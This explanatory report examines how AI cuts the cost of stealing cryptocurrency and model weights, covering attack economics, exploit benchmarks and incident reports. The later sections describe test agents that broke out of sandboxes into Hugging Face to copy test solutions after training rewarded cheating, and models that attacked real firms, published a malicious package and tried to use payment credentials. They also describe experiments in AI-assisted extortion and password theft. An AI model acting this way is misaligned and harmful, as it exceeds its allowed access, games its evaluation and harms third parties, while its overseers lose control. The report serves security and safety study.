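# How AI changes the risk of theft of money and model weights, and whether security spending rises in response

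## What could be stolen, and why might theft change security spending?

Digital theft means taking money or information from computer systems without the owner's permission. It has usually required skill or a lot of labour, because the thief had to find a weakness in a system or talk a person into handing over access. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a good part of both jobs. This has raised particular concern about the theft of money, especially cryptocurrency, and of AI model weights, the files of numbers that make a trained model work. Some writers on security are partly hopeful because they think easier theft will cause many small losses early on, and that these losses will push owners to pay for better security before anyone can carry out the worst thefts.

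### Money

How much a thief keeps depends on whether anyone can undo the payment. A bank transfer passes through institutions that know their customers and can freeze accounts. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) set up a Recovery Asset Team in February 2018 to request such freezes. According to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, if a victim's report meets the team's criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. This works only while the money is still there, so quick reporting matters.

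Most cryptocurrency has no such bank. It exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Anyone with a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can send the coins in it, and nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it. The main exception is stablecoins, which are tied to the value of an ordinary currency, because the large issuers can freeze their own coins. Two of them, Tether and Circle, froze roughly $2.4 billion after thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, according to RTTNews' *Binance Hit By Record $6.3 Bln Crypto Hack* (2026).

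Americans reported $20.877 billion of internet-crime losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025, and more than half of that involved cryptocurrency, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). Most of the money went to scams, in which victims send the payment themselves. David Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, attributes only a small fraction of the losses in the FBI's yearly series to hacking.

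Some cryptocurrency is held in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds automatically. A contract's code is typically public and no human approves its payments, so a mistake in the code can let a stranger withdraw the money directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project with the AI company Anthropic, give the example of Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrency. Balancer's program rounded numbers in the wrong direction, and in November 2025 an attacker used this error to withdraw over $120 million of other users' funds.

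### Model weights

An AI model such as those behind chatbots uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a user's text into an answer. These numbers are adjusted during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Companies such as Meta publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them. Theft is a concern for closed models, whose owners keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only remotely.

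A copy of a model's weights is worth stealing because the thief avoids nearly all of the expense of developing the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models at the time. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that this computing power would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

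Theft also removes the owner's control over how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief can strip out the refusals and pass the altered model on to others, and that a rival country could erase years of technological disadvantage through theft. The owner also has no equivalent of freezing an account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can recall weights once they are available for public download, because people can keep private copies or post the file again elsewhere.

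A company can keep model weights in a few places and guard them closely, because they form a discrete digital object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in documents, messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

The owner of stolen weights may never find out about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the company's service keeps running. Stolen money is easier to notice because it disappears from the owner's wallet. According to RAND, most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go on for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

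The two assets also differ in who is harmed when they are stolen. When coins are stolen from an exchange, the exchange or its customers lose money immediately. An AI company whose weights are copied still has its model. It may lose part of its lead over competitors, but much of the possible harm, such as cyberattacks carried out with the stolen model, falls on people who had no say in the company's security budget. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create.

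### The stages of a theft

Thefts of money and of weights go through much the same steps, though the hard step is not the same for both.

A thief first looks for something valuable behind defences that look beatable. For smart contracts, this mostly means reading, since the code and the balance are often both public. For model weights, the few companies with the best models are well known, so the thief looks for a careless employee, a supplier with weak security or old software.

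An attacker then needs a way into the system. One way is through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. Software makers issue patches to fix the flaws they learn about, so attackers often go after systems whose owners have not installed the patch. Attackers place more value on zero-days, which are flaws the makers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. Many thieves need no software flaw because they trick an employee into giving up a password or take over the laptop of someone who has access. Cryptocurrency thefts therefore fall into two broad types. A code exploit uses a flaw in a smart contract's program, as at Balancer, while an infrastructure compromise goes through the people, keys, laptops or signing systems that control the funds.

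The first computer an intruder enters rarely holds the asset they want, so they usually have to gain wider permissions and move from one computer to the next to reach it. A code exploit largely skips this step because the faulty program itself holds the asset.

Money and weights differ most in how a thief gets them out. Cryptocurrency leaves by an ordinary transaction. Most of the Binance money was gone in about 20 minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM Labs, cited by the Czech public television channel ČT24 in *Největší krádež v historii kryptoměn*. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND says this helps defenders because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

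After a theft, the thief still has to turn what was stolen into money or put it to use. Someone who steals cryptocurrency has to launder it by moving it through other wallets and services while investigators trace it on the public ledger. Using stolen weights requires suitable computers and people who know how to run a large model, so a thief who lacks either needs a buyer who has both.

### Who the thieves are

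Criminals mostly want money and have little reason to prefer a hard target to an easy one. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets now sell them ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires.

States have more patience and far more resources, and they may want either asset. North Korea is the clearest case of a state that steals money. Hackers tied to it are blamed for taking $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. If that is a yearly figure, one theft that size would pay for about two to four years of those operations, before laundering costs. States are the most dangerous thieves of model weights. RAND's scale of security levels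 runs from SL1, protection against amateurs, to SL5, protection against the top operations of the most capable states.

Insiders are employees or contractors who already have some access, so they can skip much of the work of getting in. Some act for themselves, while others work for a gang or government that bribed them, blackmailed them, or got them hired. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

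The newest risk is theft by an AI system that nobody told to steal. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to get the solution to the test.

### From cheaper theft to better security

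The hopeful argument is that AI makes theft easier, thefts then grow, and the losses make owners pay for security. The economist Robin Hanson made nearly all of this argument in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, a May 2026 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson wrote that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but most were in too much of a hurry to sell their products. The resulting security holes did limited damage because finding and using them took people a lot of work.

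AI lowers the attack cost by taking over attackers' work. The attack cost is what an attacker spends per target on labour, tools and computing. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), argues that hacking once required skill, that ready-made tools then let unskilled people join in, and that most of today's AI systems, not just the leading ones, can carry out attacks automatically. Xiao and colleagues paid an average of $1.22 per smart contract to have an AI agent search for a usable flaw. The main reason for doubt is that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a successful theft may not become cheaper overall.

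If theft does get easier, more targets become worth robbing and more people become able to rob them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes two specialists at the security company Sysdig. Conor Sherman sees attackers pursuing goals they would once have passed over. Crystal Morin thinks a person with no relevant skills could repeat a recent AI-run ransomware attack (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The growth should start with small targets. Manheim's examples of insecure things that hardly anyone bothers to attack are unpatched email servers, toy drones and ordinary people's social media accounts, whereas large reserves of money and the weights of leading models usually have stronger protection. However, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that new capabilities do not by themselves produce more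 attacks, because using a new exploit on a real target still takes considerable skill and infrastructure.

Losses from theft could lead companies to spend more on security. Hanson expects cheap hacking to make software firms much keener to rewrite their products on secure designs, with AI's help, but only after perhaps a few years in which most software is easy to break into. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Jordan Schneider asked whether the 2026 escapes of models from their test environments might frighten AI developers into taking more care. Saxe replied that basic, well-known security practices would have stopped those incidents.

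Smaller thefts can help prevent the worst ones only if companies respond in time. A company cannot undo the theft of a highly capable model's weights, so it has to act on an earlier, smaller loss, such as another firm's stolen coins or a minor break-in of its own, and finish the expensive security work while its weights are still hard to reach. Manheim doubts that the will to do this will appear, and expects apathy to last long after the losses have become unacceptable. In *Why Security Comes First*, Miles Brundage doubts there is enough time, because secure chips and data centres take longer to build than the gap between one generation of AI models and the next.

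## Why are so many insecure systems never robbed, and what do cheap AI attackers change?

Thieves leave most insecure computers alone because robbing them does not pay. Someone who steals for a living needs the average takings from an attack to exceed its cost, so a target is worth attacking only if

chance of success × value taken > attack cost.

Suppose an attack costs $2,000 per target, mostly for a skilled person's time, and works 5% of the time. The thief needs an average of twenty attempts for each success, so attacking is profitable only if targets are worth more than $40,000. If an equally successful AI agent costs $20 per target, that threshold falls to $400. Even if the agent succeeds only 1% of the time, the threshold is $2,000.

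The value in this formula is what the thief gets, which can be far less than what the victim loses. WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025).

### Security through lack of interest

The same calculation protects toy drones, unpatched email servers and much else. Manheim, who gives these examples, calls such targets "secure-by-apathy" and expects AI to expose them to large-scale automated attacks.

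*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 paper by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, argues that low profits keep most internet users from harm in a given year, because an attack has to pay on average across everyone the thief tries it on. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

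Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates attacks that take about the same work however many people they reach, such as a mass email, from attacks that take some work for each victim. A thief who does the extra work needs richer victims to justify it. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so this thief ignores nearly everyone. Thieves were also too few to target everyone. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley pointed out that even two million attackers would have been outnumbered a thousand to one by the two billion people then online.

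Finding profitable victims is itself difficult. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the thief needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley shows that the thief then needs a visible sign, such as a job or an address, that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Signs that good are rare. Even mammograms, after decades of work, give a positive result only about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it.

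Cheap attacks make the search for profitable targets much easier. If an attempt costs $20 instead of $2,000 and a success still brings in $40,000, the thief breaks even with one success in 2,000 attempts. The sign used to pick targets then needs to be only five times as common among profitable targets as among the rest, so it can be much less informative than a mammogram.

However, many insecure devices are worth almost nothing to a thief. Herley cites prices of roughly $100 to $180 per thousand for access to hacked computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. Those prices are more than a decade old, but if the value is still close to that, a $20 attack loses money. Cheaper attacks alone are therefore not enough to make the toy drones and neglected email servers that Manheim mentions worth robbing. The thief would also have to make more money from each one or use it to reach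 a more valuable target.

### Tailored attacks on small victims

AI may also be able to increase how much thieves take. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examines what criminals could do with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It starts from a formula much like the one above, in which a thief earns the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit.

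Most of the work of breaking into a program is the same however many people use it. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so thieves concentrate on popular software. They also attack all their victims in the same way, usually with ransomware, because working out what each person would pay most to protect takes too long. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs weaken both limits. A model can look for flaws in software that no person would bother to study, and it can read everything on a victim's computer to find the best way to make money from it.

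The researchers tested the search for flaws on 200 add-ons for the Chrome web browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read the code and reported problems in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw before counting the human checking. They judged this too expensive to be profitable at the time, because the average reward for finding a flaw of the same type in software from companies with millions of users was only $501. Only one developer of the faulty add-ons replied when the researchers wrote to them, which fits Manheim's picture of apathy.

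To test tailored extortion, the researchers used half a million public emails from 150 employees of Enron, a US energy company. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. Without being told what to look for, the model found that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails would cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee. If the affair were the only secret worth money, a blackmailer would have to collect several thousand dollars from that one victim just to cover the computing bill.

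But the price of a given ability falls quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better than the original GPT-4 at spotting passwords in the same emails and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. A similar fall would cut the blackmailer's bill to tens of dollars.

Another test assumed that an attacker had already broken into the web servers. The researchers set up five servers running different software and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change each one to secretly send users' passwords to the attacker. The same instructions worked on all five, although one server did not restart properly. A competent programmer could make this change to any one server, but writing a single program that handles every kind would be very hard.

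These experiments are good evidence that AI can help a thief make more money from a break-in, but weaker evidence about the cost of breaking in, because apart from the add-on study they mostly assume that the thief already has access. Later studies have measured some of that cost. For example, Xiao and colleagues paid $1.22 per smart contract to search for flaws. The models' mistakes are less of a problem for a thief than for most businesses. If a tenth of the attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the thief loses about a tenth of the income.

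### Organisations that are slow to update

Companies are more promising targets than toy drones, and many have weak defences. Murphy and Stone call those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late "trailing-edge organizations". In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

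Some of these businesses may have reasonably bet that nobody would attack them. Murphy and Stone think the bet used to be a good one because attacks needed skilled people at many steps and such people were scarce, especially where legal software jobs paid well. Some capable attackers held back because investigators could trace them through habits such as reusing code. AI can do more of the work itself, coach beginners through the rest and leave fewer personal traces. Schneier adds that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually pick up a professional code of ethics, but someone who gets the ability from an AI tool does not.

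Late patching also becomes riskier. Attackers can learn from a patch that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, but turning that into a working exploit used to take expert effort. One researcher reports building exploits for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the record of changes to the software. A company that takes two weeks to install a patch would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

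Murphy and Stone's main example is the US credit-reporting company Equifax. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a critical flaw in it. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down at the end of July. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches, but the company had not acted on the audit's recommendations.

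The hackers worked for a state, so the prospect of little profit would not have deterred them from attacking Equifax. The case is more useful as a test of Manheim's prediction that apathy will outlast heavy losses. Experian, a direct competitor, had suffered a breach of similar size a few years earlier, and Equifax still left known problems unfixed. After its own breach, three of its top executives left, it agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, and it rebuilt its security division. Equifax acted only after it suffered a loss itself, which counts against the hope that small thefts will warn everyone else.

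Manheim attributes the apathy to the fact that the companies able to fix the problem are not responsible for doing so. Murphy and Stone put more weight on slow organisations and staff shortages. They agree that AI will help defenders, and think that an automatic inventory of systems would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten server. But each company has to fit such tools to its own mixture of old systems, which takes time and money. They also warn against waiting for an attack before spending. If many companies are hit at around the same time, they will all be trying to hire the same few specialists, and replacing old systems can take years even with enough staff.

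### Costs that AI may not lower

Breaking in is only part of the expense of a theft. To simulate an attacker who had slipped malicious code into a large bank's web page, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate the site and send $500 to a chosen account. This took 11 clicks, 7 typed entries and about $3 of computing. The researchers passed the model's commands to the page by hand, and a real thief would also have had to get past the second confirmation the bank requires before it pays a new recipient.

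Keeping stolen money is harder than stealing a password. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that US banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password, because they have to refund consumers for nearly all fraud that uses stolen passwords. Otherwise, any customer could move their own savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect the refund. The paper lists five thefts from small organisations in which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million.

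Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and forward it by an irreversible method. Many mules think they have a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a mule receives $9,000, keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 to the thief. The bank then takes back the $9,000, so the mule loses $8,100. Most mules can be used only once, and a 2010 estimate was that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. When mules are that scarce, an AI system that steals more logins adds very little to the amount thieves can take.

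The thresholds in the worked example rise if each successful theft also takes $1,000 of human work to cash out. At $2,000 per attack and a 5% success rate, a target then has to be worth more than $41,000 for an attack to be profitable. At $20 per attack, the threshold is $1,400. The cost of an attack has fallen 100-fold but the threshold only about 29-fold, and it can't fall below $1,000 however cheap attacks become.

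AI may lower some of this cost too. Recruiting a mule mostly means writing convincing messages about a fake job, which language models do well. But the mule still needs a real bank account, and banks check identity before opening one.

A thief can usually transfer stolen cryptocurrency irreversibly without a money mule, and laundering is the main cost left after the break-in. Carlini and colleagues give Bitcoin as an example of a technology that changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. Florêncio and Herley's evidence covers only US consumers' bank accounts, so it is a poor guide to cryptocurrency theft. Cheap AI attackers will probably do more damage through cryptocurrency theft, and through extortion paid in cryptocurrency, than by robbing ordinary bank accounts.

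Unlike most insecure systems, model weights were never protected by a lack of interest from attackers. If stolen weights were worth the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, a 1% chance of getting them would justify spending up to $780,000 on the attempt, which is enough to pay skilled people. Herley also limits the argument to thieves who want a profit, and a state may not care about profit. Cheaper attacks are therefore unlikely to create the motive to steal weights, but they could let more groups afford to try. They could also make an AI company's employees and small suppliers worth attacking as a way into the company, even if they own nothing worth stealing.

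Competition could reduce what each thief earns, and perhaps the total stolen. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords, to fishing in waters open to everyone. Each theft leaves less for other thieves, partly because victims become more careful. New thieves keep arriving until the average one earns no more than they could in other work. Better tools then leave thieves worse off, because the tools attract more people to a shrinking pool of money.

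In a simple version of their model, thieves put in E units of effort a year and together steal E × (100 − E). Each unit of effort brings in 100 − E, and thieves keep joining until this falls to what a unit costs them. If a unit costs 40, effort settles at 60 and the total stolen is 2,400. If better tools cut the cost to 10, effort rises to 90 but the total stolen falls to 900.

Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing was already overcrowded in this way. The same formula gives the opposite result where there are few thieves to start with. Cutting the cost from 90 to 60 then raises effort from 10 to 40 and the total stolen from 900 to 2,400. Targets that nobody has bothered to attack are closer to this second case, so cheap AI should increase theft from them, at least at first. Thieves attack more in both cases, so defenders would face more attacks even if thieves stole less.

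## How much can AI agents steal in controlled tests?

Smart contracts give the clearest measure of what AI agents can steal, because researchers can copy the whole target, let an agent attack the copy and count the money it takes. (An agent is a model that can run commands, look at the results and try again without a person's help.) Xiao and colleagues did this in December 2025 with SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

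### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

For each contract, the researchers made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. They gave the agent the contract's code and balances, ordinary programming tools, and up to an hour to write a program that would take the money. An attempt succeeded if the agent ended with at least 0.1 coins more than it started with. Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract, and together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. The simulated takings came to $550.1 million at the exchange rates on the days of the real thefts.

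The contracts came from a public collection of working exploit scripts, so the models may have seen some of those scripts in training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended (March 2025 for most models and June 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5). Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or about 56%, taking at most $4.6 million.

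The total fell from $550.1 million on the full set to $4.6 million on the newer set because the newer set had about an eleventh as many successes, and each was worth about an eleventh as much on average ($240,000 instead of $2.7 million). The success rate was no lower than the 51% on the full set, so the smaller total doesn't show that the models had mostly been remembering answers. Memory may still have helped them on the older contracts, because the newer ones may have been easier to exploit.

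Even the $240,000 average is misleading, because two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 share about $370,000, or roughly $22,000 each. On one of those two contracts, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using the same flaw, because Opus 4.5 went on to drain every pool of money the flaw affected. A plain success rate would not show that difference, which would matter to a thief. But a model's dollar total depends mostly on how it did on one or two contracts, so the trend Xiao and colleagues report, in which simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months over the year, is fragile.

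Every contract in SCONE-bench was also known to have a flaw, whereas a real thief has to search through many contracts that don't. To test agents on that kind of search, the researchers started from 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that were tokens with published code, recent trading and at least $1,000 of tradeable funds. None had a known flaw. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

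In the first, the programmers wrote a function to let people calculate their rewards but forgot to make it read-only, so each use gave the caller extra tokens. The second let anyone claim trading fees if a token's creator had not named someone to receive them.

GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. In the earlier formula, the chance of success was 2 in 2,849 and the average takings were $1,847, so each contract was worth about $1.30 to attack, and the attack cost was $1.22. That margin is small, and it leaves out the cost of building the agent and laundering the money. There was also competition for the money. A real attacker used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the first.

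The profit is likely to grow. Thieves could choose targets more carefully, and the median amount of text a Claude model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. A 70% fall in the cost of the whole scan would bring it to about $1,000 and raise the profit to about $2,700.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported results on an updated SCONE-bench in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The benchmark used 12 exploits from after January 1, 2026, later than the training data of any model tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded at all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million. Much of the difference came from Truebit, which only one other model exploited, and Makina, which no other model did. The $35 million isn't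 directly comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts were different and may have held more money.

### Exploits for browsers and operating systems

Ordinary software protects most other assets, so two newer tests measure whether agents can build working exploits for known flaws in it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and in the core (kernel) of the Linux operating system. An AI agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret string called a flag. An attempt counted only if the agent used the intended flaw.

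Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for the main runs. These defences include shuffling where a program keeps things in memory, so an attacker can't predict the locations, and walling off parts of memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The table gives the number of working exploits for the two best models.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
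|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and over 80% of GPT-5.5's. But the totals understate what a thief could do. They exclude 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured through flaws other than the intended one, though a thief could use any flaw that worked. Mythos Preview also kept finding exploits when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit with defences off, including the cost of failed attempts.

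*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept the defences on. It gave models 41 known V8 flaws along with the patch that fixed each one, which is roughly the position of a thief attacking a company that is slow to update. It scored progress in steps, from running the faulty code to crashing the program, escaping the walled-off memory and finally running any code the attacker chooses. The eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, reached the final step, and it did so on a single flaw, using OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of the 41, or 21 counting a second set of runs with extra prompting, as Cheng and colleagues report.

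Each Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average. With three runs per flaw, the main test cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 full exploits. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, about seven times what each of the model's exploits cost.

These scores rose quickly. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Some of that score probably came from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled one from a later year and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this test, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed more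 steps. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, against 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits in May, a score of 17.5%. OpenAI has since used a revised set of 869 tasks and removed the time limit, so ability may have risen less than the scores did.

OpenAI also tested Astra without giving it a flaw to exploit. Experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and supervised for safety, but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that ran code outside the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took up to 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full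 control of a hardened operating system.

### Break-ins during testing

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents used zero-days (software flaws unknown to the developer) and login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the incident that the agents also copied test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

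The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Training had rewarded the research model for increasingly elaborate cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but they kept going because ExploitGym's published rules also require agents to use the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

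Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. OpenAI had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It believes the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

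OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the research model's weights, moved staff to security and safety work, and tightened access to model weights. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This is roughly what we would expect if the hopeful argument is right. But OpenAI gives Astra's hacking ability as a separate reason for the changes, so it might have made many of them without the incident.

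OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three cases, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model could reach the internet.

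Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

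Mythos 5 also came close to stealing money. It needed an email address to publish the package, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that did not require one.

Anthropic first described the three cases as mainly human operational errors, because the models had reason to think the targets were simulated. On September 9, it revised that view and disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away evidence that they should stop. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's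 behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a fifth case on August 4. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on live systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

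### Attacking a defended organisation

The SCONE-bench results should carry over fairly well to real code exploits, because a program that can steal from a copy of a contract would often work on the original. The main differences are that the agents had no rivals and started with a million coins, although a real attacker can sometimes borrow a large sum for the length of one transaction. But Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on stolen private keys or on tricking people, so the results don't show how well agents could compromise infrastructure, which a thief would usually have to do to rob a well-run exchange.

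The exploit tests are further from a real theft. They leave out most of the other stages, and they usually give the agent a known flaw, the source code and an unmonitored target it can attack repeatedly. The security company Irregular tested Astra separately on several of the skills a theft involves, and OpenAI published the results. Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 100% on simulated network attacks, but 52% on avoiding detection. When Irregular had it attack real software and hardware, it solved 86 of 226 challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat a hardened browser and operating system, so the two groups probably chose different targets or set different standards for "hardened".

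The break-ins are useful here because the victims were real. Anthropic says its models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations it had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed. That is good evidence that AI agents can rob poorly defended organisations without anyone directing each step. Hugging Face had better defences and caught the intruders, but only after they had reached its production systems. Those agents pooled their work and used a very large amount of computing. OpenAI has not said what that computing cost, so it's hard to tell whether an ordinary criminal could afford a similar attack.

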